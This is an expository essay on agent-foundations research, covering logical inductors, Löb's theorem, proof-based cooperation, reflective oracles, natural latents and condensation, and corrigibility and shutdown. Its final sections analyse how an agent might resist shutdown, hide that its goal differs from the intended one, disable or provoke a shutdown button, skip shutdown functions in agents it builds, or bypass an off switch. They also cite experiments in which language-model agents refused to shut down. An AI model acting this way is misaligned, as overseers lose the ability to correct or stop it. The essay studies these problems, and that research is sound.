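### What logical inductors can and cannot do

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the condition, usually by describing a trader that would profit if the property failed. Prices converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem priced at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0.

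Logical inductors also learn patterns well before the prover confirms them. Suppose a sequence of theorems is easy to write down but hard to prove, so that the first takes the prover 1 day, the second 10, the third 100 and so on. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches 1. If it stayed lower, a trader could keep buying these theorems and eventually collect on each. If nobody can predict the late digits of π efficiently, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 0.1.

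Even sentences about the market itself cause no contradiction. For example, each day n can have a sentence that means "my price on day n is below 80 cents". The sentence is true and worth buying at any price below 80 cents, and false and worth selling at 80 cents or more. Its price converges to 80 cents and stays so close that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. The traders' rules have to be continuous because if a trader could switch from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, no price would balance the market.

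The algorithm is unusable in practice. It searches for prices by brute force, and nobody can direct it to a particular question. Its guarantees apply in the long run, and no general formula can specify how long that is for a logical inductor. Such a formula would give a deadline for the price of any provable sentence to pass any given level below $1, such as 99 cents. The price of an unprovable sentence stays below some such level, so it would eventually miss a deadline. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence is provable by waiting for either a proof or a missed deadline, but no algorithm can decide that for every sentence.

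Logical induction nonetheless gives a good account of what ideal reasoning about unproved logical facts would look like, which was one of Soares and Fallenstein's original questions. It plays the role that Shannon's full game tree played for chess. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls it a "partial solution", which seems right.

The five-and-ten problem remains. To solve it, an agent needs sensible beliefs about what would follow from an action it can prove it won't take. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that a counterexample would imply the existence of a certain kind of elliptic curve. Once the theorem was proved, a counterexample implied everything, including that 1 = 2. A logical inductor may well have reasonable beliefs about such cases before a proof is found,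 but no theorem guarantees that it will.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Löb's theorem also makes robust delegation difficult. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. The agent cannot check the successor's proofs in advance, because the successor is meant to find proofs that the agent cannot. It would like to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only on a proof of safety and whatever the successor proves is true.

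The problem is the step "whatever the successor proves is true". If □P means "P is provable", the agent needs to prove □P → P for every statement P about safety, but by Löb's theorem it can prove this only for statements it can already prove. If it could prove □P → P for every P, it could prove every P, including false ones, and its logic would be inconsistent.

The short proof of Löb's theorem starts by assuming that a system can prove □P → P. A standard method for making sentences refer to themselves then gives a sentence S that is provably equivalent to □S → P.

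1. If S is provable, then □S → P is provable, because the two are equivalent.
2. If S is provable, then □S is provable too, because the system can check the proof. Combining this with step 1, P is provable. So □S → □P.
3. By assumption, □P → P. So □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S. It can therefore prove □S, and with step 3 it can prove P.

An agent can trust a successor whose logic is weaker than its own, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes. But if each generation has to be weaker than the last, the agent's descendants become less and less able to reason. Dropping the requirement that the agent justify its trust leads to what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to press a button at some point can decide every day that its future self will press it, and so never press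 it.

Logical inductors avoid part of this obstacle because they use probabilities. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95 per cent, a logical inductor already gives that sentence at least 95 per cent. Paradoxical sentences are an exception. One example is a sentence that means "the inductor will later give this sentence a probability below 50 per cent". If the later probability is exactly 50 per cent, the sentence is false, so the inductor gives it a low probability on that supposition.

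A logical inductor that reasons about arithmetic also becomes confident that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, even if that length grows over time as fast as any computable function. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent in general.

This explains how a reasoner can trust its own later beliefs, but an agent that delegates to a successor must also trust what the successor will do. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the results on successors cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

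### Cooperation by proof

The same theorem can help agents that need to trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied computer programs that play this game and can read each other's code. One of these programs looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

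It is not obvious what two such programs will do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so perhaps both search in vain and defect. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Let a mean that the first program cooperates and b that the second does. By their design,

a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a

Let P be the statement that both cooperate, "a and b".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then a is provable and b is provable, since each is half of P.
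2. Because b is provable, the first program finds the proof and cooperates. Because a is provable, so does the second. So P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove □P → P, using only the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

The argument has the same form as the one in the five-and-ten problem, where a statement also becomes true because an agent acts on a proof of it. In the five-and-ten problem the agent takes the smaller bill as a result, but here both players benefit.

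The two programs don't have to be copies of each other or even written in the same programming language. Neither can be exploited, because if the opponent is going to defect, there is no proof in a sound logic that it cooperates. The proof above assumes an unlimited search, but a bounded version of Löb's theorem extends the result to programs with a search limit, provided the limit is high enough.

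James Payor later found a related lemma whose proof needs no self-referring sentence. If a system can prove that □(□P → P) implies P, it can prove P. The lemma suits agents that cooperate once they can prove that provable cooperation would lead to actual cooperation. Researchers are still working on the subject, and LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index lists a November 2025 post comparing Payor's result with Löb's.

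These results show that agents can predict each other without an endless regress, and that the predictions can support cooperation even in a single round. They don't solve decision theory in general. The program described above cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, although it would gain by defecting. When players prefer different agreements, the proof doesn't determine which one they should reach. The proof also assumes that agents can read each other's code and prove things about it, an assumption that doesn't hold for large neural networks.

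### Reflective oracles

Most agents have to learn how others behave instead of reading their code. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game learn to predict one another if each initially gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a broad class of strategies in which players can meet this condition. The class must include the best strategy for a player who believes that the others' strategies come from it.

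Small classes of strategies can work. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed date, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The class of all computable strategies fails because the best response to a mixture of them is generally not computable, so it falls outside the class. AIXI cannot appear in its own hypotheses for the same reason. The class of all strategies, computable or not, is too large for a useful prior.

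Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way round this in 2015, using programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "does program T, on input x, output α with a probability greater than p?", where T can itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it can answer at random if the two are equal.

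Random answers prevent contradictions when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. For example, a program might output β if the oracle says the program's probability of outputting α is above 1/2, and output α otherwise. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output β, and if it always answered no, the program would always output α, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs α with a probability of exactly 1/2, where random answers are allowed. A fixed-point theorem shows that an oracle can answer every such question consistently, including questions about programs that never halt.

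With an oracle of this kind, an agent can find the probability of another agent's next move without simulating it. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. The other agent can do the same to it, and neither enters an endless loop. To choose between two actions, an agent asks the oracle which has the higher expected reward. If they tie, the oracle answers at random and the agent follows that answer.

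*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proved that if a Bayesian agent's hypotheses include every environment computable with the oracle, its best strategy is also computable with the oracle. Those environments can therefore contain other agents of equal power. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, 2025) points out that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and provides one.

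They show that in a known, endlessly repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs about each other come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, for instance, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players show each side half the time. A Bayesian player never has a reason to randomise, but when both sides are equally good, the oracle can break the tie randomly.

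When players don't know the rules of the game, the theorem requires them to explore. From time to time, each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is close to the best available then approaches one.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses at each answer that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Wyeth and Hutter argue that this makes a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle easier to approximate than the original, as far as current proofs show. This version also avoids the difficulty that made joint AIXI fail, because the agent's own actions now come from a process within its hypotheses.

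Others have since built on the method. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles to define an embedded agent with a joint model of its actions and observations. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that predicts the total reward that will follow each action instead of modelling its environment. They prove that its behaviour comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run if its hypotheses contain a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because the agent's future rewards depend on its own future choices, but reflective oracles provide a way to meet it. The result doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem, because that theorem is about agents that can pursue many goals and this agent pursues a single reward.

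Reflective oracles explain how agents of equal power can have accurate, mutually consistent beliefs about each other, but partly by assumption, because all the players share one oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle's answers can determine which one the players expect, so the theory doesn't explain how strangers would arrive at the same expectations. The players also treat one another's choices as independent of their own, so they would defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, while the programs that search for proofs would cooperate.

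The agents in this theory still have unlimited computing power, know all the consequences of their beliefs, and interact with the world only through fixed actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter regard the unlimited computing power as a serious shortcoming, since it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself. Logical induction drops the assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, but it isn't a theory of action. Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent would need to choose actions without knowing all those consequences, while being smaller than the world it reasons about.

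## Concepts that different minds could share

An agent smaller than its world cannot keep track of every detail, so it needs concepts that summarise many details. People can read an AI system's knowledge, or specify its goals, only if its concepts match theirs. For example, a researcher might look inside a medical system for a belief about whether a patient is in pain. But the system might predict everything it needs to about patients using variables that don't match pain or anything else people have a word for.

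*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a problem raised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. In practice, minds seem to agree more than this suggests. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a word is likely to mean. The paper also cites evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. But these networks learn mostly from text and images that people made, so the similarity may come from the data.

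John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives another possible reason. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth writes that abstraction usually means summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. This summary can be far smaller than the full description. He hypothesises that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at approximately the same ones.

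### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that an agent can observe. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂. In terms of entropy, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

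*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a simple example of a natural latent, using a toy text. A fair coin flip sets the topic to animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal chance. The topic is a natural latent over any two words, because either word reveals it and, given the topic, neither word gives any more information about the other. The first word trivially meets the mediation condition, but it is not a natural latent because the second word doesn't determine it.

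For an exact natural latent to exist, X₁ and X₂ must always agree on some fact and be independent in every other respect. If "cat" had even a tiny chance of appearing with "saw", the toy text would have no exact natural latent. Interesting cases are therefore usually approximate. Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is the temperature of a gas. Any moderately large region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in well-separated regions are nearly independent.

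### Why a natural latent can be translated

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, each of which meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, without knowing what his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The main step is to show that any variable Λ that meets the mediation condition determines any variable Λ′ that meets the redundancy condition, because X₁ and X₂ both contain Λ′ and Λ accounts for everything they share. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but a proof in the style of *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* needs only entropy. Let I(U; V | Λ) be the information that U and V give about each other once an observer knows Λ.

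1. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is the part that X₁ would remove, I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ), plus the part that would remain. The part that would remain is at most H(Λ′ | X₁).
2. X₁ cannot reveal more about Λ′ than it reveals about Λ′ and X₂ together. So the part it removes is at most I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(X₁; Λ′ | Λ, X₂).
3. The last of these terms is at most H(Λ′ | X₂), because X₁ cannot remove more uncertainty than X₂ leaves.

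Together, these steps give

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

When the conditions hold exactly, every term on the right is zero, so Λ determines Λ′. When they hold approximately, the terms are small, and Λ leaves little uncertainty about Λ′.

Bob's variable meets the mediation condition and Alice's natural latent meets the redundancy condition, so his determines hers. No condition weaker than redundancy would guarantee this, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so hers has to be a function of each. If both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other, and they differ only in how their values are labeled.

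Alice could be a person and Bob an AI system. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, and Bob's internal variables account for everything X₁ and X₂ share, then those variables determine the concept. A researcher could in principle read the concept from them, but the theorem doesn't provide the translation, which might be very hard to find or compute.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same two parts and make exactly the same predictions about them. In an earlier post, *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell showed that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee nearly equivalent natural latents. This is a serious gap, since no person and AI system will ever predict exactly the same things.

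### Two runs of tosses

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and somebody tosses it in two runs of 1,000 tosses each. The two runs are independent given the bias, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

Let Λ′ be the side that came up more often in the first run. The first run determines Λ′, and the second nearly does. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second run leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′ on average, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. The inequality above then implies that the bias leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. Their own general bound, which counts the larger redundancy error twice, is 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.041 bits.

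The majority side is not a natural latent, however, because it accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two runs share. The exact bias is too detailed to be one, since no finite run determines it exactly. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth is a compromise. One run leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the rounded bias, and the rounded bias leaves about 0.9 of the 3.9 shared bits unexplained.

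Finer rounding reduces the second error but increases the first. This tradeoff remains with longer runs, but they share more information, so the errors are smaller relative to the shared information. Wentworth and Lorell expect a die's bias to be an approximate natural latent over two runs of rolls, which seems right only in this relative sense.

Wentworth and Lorell had previously also used a looser redundancy condition, which requires only that X₂ add no information about Λ once X₁ is known. For example, a foggy mirror and goose pimples might give the same information about the temperature, so that someone who had seen one would learn nothing more about it from the other, though neither reveals the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever some variable approximately meets the looser conditions, another approximately meets the strict ones. In this example, the second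 variable might be whether the mirror fogs at that temperature. They published a proof in August 2025, but a note later added to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* withdraws it because one step was invalid. A new proof followed in August 2026.

### Natural latents and causal states

To compare natural latents with causal states, let X₁ be the past of a process and X₂ its future. The past and future are always independent given the causal state, and the past always determines that state. The causal state is therefore a natural latent exactly when the future determines it too. The uncertainty about the causal state that remains once the future is known is the statistical complexity minus the excess entropy, C − E.

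In the even process, where 1s come in blocks of even length, C and E are both 0.918 bits, so the causal state is a natural latent. In the golden mean process, which never emits two 0s in a row, C is 0.918 bits but E is only 0.252. The future leaves 0.667 bits of the causal state undetermined, so the causal state is not a natural latent.

Only the causal state could be a natural latent between past and future. Any such latent would be a function of the past that loses nothing relevant to the future, so by the minimality theorem it would determine the causal state. The causal state meets the mediation condition, so it would also determine the latent, and the two would be the same variable. A process with finite C therefore has a natural latent between its past and future only if C = E.

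The golden mean process shows how translation can fail. Suppose one observer explains the process with the last symbol and another explains it with the next symbol. Either variable makes the past and the future independent. But if the next symbol is a 1, the last symbol is equally likely to have been a 0 or a 1, so the second observer's variable doesn't determine the first's.

The two theories therefore offer different guarantees. Any optimal summary of the past determines the causal state, but the hidden state of the mechanism that generates the data may not determine it. If a natural latent exists, even that hidden state determines the natural latent. This guarantee is stronger but applies to fewer processes. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents where part of a system's state changes much more slowly than the rest. In ordinary text, the subject of a document is probably close to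 a natural latent between its first and second halves, while the grammatical state of a half-finished sentence is not.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) presents a rival account that deals with a whole system of concepts at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the analogy of an information desk, where clerks keep notebooks tagged with the questions each one helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible in total. With one huge notebook, the clerk would have to fetch all the text on every visit, while a separate notebook for each question would repeat whatever the answers have in common.

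In the probabilistic version, the notebooks are latent variables and their length is measured by entropy. A notebook with more tags can help decode a narrower one, so only the information the narrower one adds counts toward the total. The total for any set of questions is at least the joint entropy of the answers. If the two are equal for every set, the condensation is perfect.

Three words in Kirchner's toy text contain 2 bits each, but any two of them together contain only 3 bits because they share a topic. If each word has its own notebook, answering a question about two words requires reading 4 bits. If one notebook contains the topic and three others each contain the remaining bit for one word, it requires reading 3 bits. Every other set of questions also requires reading only the minimum number of bits, so this condensation is perfect.

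Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must agree. For any group of variables, the concepts that apply to the whole group, including those that also apply to variables outside it, contain the same information in both condensations. He also proved an approximate version. The topic is both a natural latent and the shared notebook of a perfect condensation. Condensation can also handle concepts that only some of the variables share and details that belong to just one.

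Perfect condensation is not always possible. In the Random-Random-XOR process, for example, a third symbol records whether two fair coin tosses differed. Any two of the three symbols are independent, so questions about one or two of them take the fewest bits to answer when each symbol has its own notebook. A question about all three then requires reading 3 bits, although the symbols contain only 2 bits of information. Demski also points out that condensation does not count the computation needed to get answers from the notebooks, and that the rule for fetching them is somewhat artificial.

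Two good condensations may not match concept by concept. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus or minus a fixed step. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) considers dividing such a walk into stretches, and those into smaller ones, with the positions at the cuts as latent variables. Two people could choose different cuts and do equally well. He expects a few of one person's variables to nearly determine each of the other's, but doesn't expect the variables to match one to one. He would also like less artificial examples.

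### A test on real networks

Kirchner scored concepts taken from small language models by how well they condense the text. He took the candidates from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), principal component analysis (PCA), and, as a control, random directions. He turned each candidate into a yes-or-no variable and tagged it with the word positions it correlated with.

He first used artificial data containing seven planted concepts, on which the SAE achieved 86 per cent of the best possible saving, well ahead of the other methods. The ranking of the methods was the same on 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories, both in a four-layer transformer and in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The SAE's most useful concept there was the phrase "once upon a time there was a". On random passages from the web, no method differed by more than about 0.1 bits from storing each word separately.

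PCA performed best on a task in which GPT-2 had to recognise which of 50 words had just been repeated. Each method could use four yes-or-no concepts. The SAE's four concepts were individual words that each appeared about 2 per cent of the time, so together they give only about 0.56 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the word. PCA's concepts were broad groups of words, each covering about a fifth of the list, and four such groups can give up to 2.9 bits.

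The score therefore seems to measure how well a method suits the data. But Kirchner did not test Eisenstat's main theorem, that representations with good scores contain the same concepts. He suggests testing it by training two SAEs from different random starts and comparing them. Such SAEs are already known to learn different features in some cases, so the outcome is uncertain.

### Rare concepts, too many concepts, and values

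Redundancy is hard to satisfy because each part of the world has to determine the concept almost completely by itself. Temperature is easy to measure in many places, but whether a patient consented freely may depend on a private conversation, the patient's state of mind and what the doctor left out, so no single piece of evidence settles it. Natural latents may therefore be rare among the concepts that matter most for safety.

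There may also be too many natural latents. Robert Adragna points out that if "dog" is a natural latent over a collection of dogs, then the grey, three-legged dogs in the collection share further properties that define another natural latent, and so on for every other subset. An AI system can't store all of these. It would probably learn the ones that apply most widely, but the translation theorem doesn't prove this.

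*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, criticised the programme's progress, its relevance to alignment and its methods. The 2025 theorem is clear progress, but it comes with no experiments on neural networks.

Agents can also share concepts and still have different values. A fraudster may have exactly the same concept of fraud as an auditor, and may need it just as much. Values can also affect which concepts an agent forms, because a condensation depends on which questions it has to answer, and agents that want different things may need answers to different questions. If an AI system shares a concept with people, developers could use that concept to express a goal. They would still have to make the system adopt the goal, and be able to correct the goal if they had chosen the wrong one.

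## Whether an agent can be made to accept correction

Developers who give an AI system the wrong goal can fix the mistake only if the system is corrigible, meaning it lets them correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the damage. It preserves the programmers' control as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

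### Why an agent might resist shutdown

The usual argument that agents will not be corrigible by default has four premises:

1. The agent chooses whatever it expects to achieve the most of some fixed goal.
2. It would achieve more of that goal by continuing to run than by shutting down.
3. It knows that people can shut it down, and it has some way to make this less likely.
4. Interfering gains it more than it costs.

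Together these imply that the agent will interfere. It doesn't need a desire to survive, because survival is useful for almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. An agent will achieve less of its current goal if the programmers replace that goal, even if it knows they meant to give it the other one all along. It therefore has a reason to hide that its goal differs from the one they intended.

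None of the premises holds for every system. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) notes that nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility. Some goals are easier to achieve by shutting down. An agent may also not know that anyone could turn it off. *The Shutdown Problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program. But the third premise becomes more plausible as developers give agents access to computers and the internet. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on language models refused to shut down before finishing a task, sometimes despite explicit instructions. The argument predicts this behaviour, but the experiments do not show that the models were pursuing a fixed goal.

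Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button would still benefit from finding a method that the penalty does not cover. Instead of adding a penalty to offset a flawed design, they want to design an agent that has no incentive to resist in the first place.

### Making the agent indifferent

To look for such an agent, they study a very simple case. The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed its shutdown button, and acts again. It has a normal goal, Uₙ, and a shutdown goal, Uₛ, which rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them so that the agent

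- shuts down if somebody presses the button,
- has no incentive to prevent this,
- has no incentive to cause it,
- builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too, and
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The simplest combination uses Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 1/2. Leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. If the agent can spend 1 unit to disable the button, it will, because 10 minus 1 leaves 9. If shutting down is instead worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15, and the agent does better by making sure somebody presses it. It might behave dangerously to provoke a press.

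Setting both values to 10 removes these incentives only until the agent's prospects change. If it won a lottery, for example, normal work would become worth more than shutting down. Utility indifference keeps the two sides balanced by adding a correction to Uₛ that depends on the agent's first action, a:

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a] − E[Uₛ | press, a]

The idea comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), in which he imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator, unless it were indifferent to being destroyed and so had no reason to.

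With the correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down if somebody presses it. But its expected utility is now E[Uₙ | no press, a], so it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues show that it therefore fails three of their requirements.

One failure is that the agent has no incentive to make the agents it builds obey a shutdown command. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It can finish the job for a value of 10, or make the machines stop on a shutdown command and finish for a value of 9.99. If somebody pressed the shutdown button, machines that kept running would lower Uₛ by 1,000, but the correction would rise by the same amount and cancel the loss. The agent therefore leaves out the shutdown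 function to gain the extra 0.01.

The other two failures are that the agent may cause a press or prevent one. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 units if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. Given that the button is not pressed, the coin must then have landed heads, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm. An agent that could not reach the button might instead commit to doing something destructive on tails, so that people would press the button. The agent also has an incentive to prevent a press that would follow good news. If there were already an arm that pressed the button on heads, no press would mean tails and a value of 0, so the agent would remove the arm and expect 5 again.

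Soares and colleagues think some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, though the five-and-ten problem shows how hard such reasoning is to define. The machinery problem looks harder, because an agent that acts only on its normal goal until the button is pressed has no reason to prepare for a press. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that utility indifference secures shutdown under certain conditions. One is that the agent can still obey, and shut down any agents it has built, whatever it did earlier, which assumes that the machinery problem doesn't arise.

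### The off-switch game

Under utility indifference, a press of the off switch gives the agent no evidence about whether its goal was right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes an agent that tries to do what a human wants, is uncertain what that is, and treats a press as evidence about it. In the game, the robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off.

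Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −15 otherwise. The expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0. If the human is a perfect judge, she allows only good actions, so the expected value of deferring to her is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

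Now suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that the action is good and the human makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 15 = 5.85, so the robot bypasses the switch. If it were only 60 per cent sure, as before, it would defer even to this human, because deferring would be worth 2.4 and acting would be worth 0.

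| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which it still defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 9.975 | 9.99 | 0.15% |

Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

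*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### How deference fails

Neth gives an example in which a small chance of error is enough to make an AI assistant better off acting without asking. The assistant, Rob, thinks that booking a certain hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, but less than 40 if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. An error rate above that is likely, because people mishear, lie and deceive themselves.

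Rob would still want to hear Alice's answer if he could ignore it. With an error rate of 2 per cent, he would book the hotel whatever she said. The off-switch game is often explained by the principle that free information never hurts a rational agent, but that principle gives Rob a reason to hear Alice's answer, not to defer to it. He might not even listen, because the principle assumes that he maximises expected utility and is sure that he will update by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that a real system could not be sure of this, partly because exact updating is computationally intractable.

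Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer to Alice if her answers are unreliable and his initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Soares and colleagues had made a similar objection to uncertain agents in general. An agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. It would study the question and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

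An AI may fail to defer to a human even when the human makes no mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI want the same thing, but each may know something the other does not. The best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown, because the human might otherwise stop an action that the AI can see is good. Measures that seem likely to help, such as giving the players more information, can make the AI less likely to defer.

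Agrawal and colleagues show that agents that would defer when acting alone may not do so when acting together. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a fallible marketing manager can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is a weighted average of the two. When the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to ask the manager, which is worth 0.49 compared with 0.48 for launching directly. But if the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from asking, because the manager might choose to run only the second campaign. The same reasoning applies to the second agent, and if neither chooses at random, the only stable outcome is that both bypass the manager.

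The example is delicate because the agents were only just willing to ask. Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference always carries over when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, but they report that it can fail for many other ways of combining the values.

### Three theorems about shutdown

Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents than those that maximise expected utility. He asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. These requirements are weaker than full corrigibility, since the agent doesn't have to repair the button or build only obedient successors.

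The first theorem concerns an agent that can, at no cost, leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. If the agent prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers the opposite, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and does not object to manipulating the button as such.

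The second theorem shows that useful agents will often have such preferences. For example, an agent that discovers facts may have a short run, ended by the button, or a long run, and may discover from zero to five facts in either. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to the short run with three. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it is indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairs. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to want the button pressed or not pressed.

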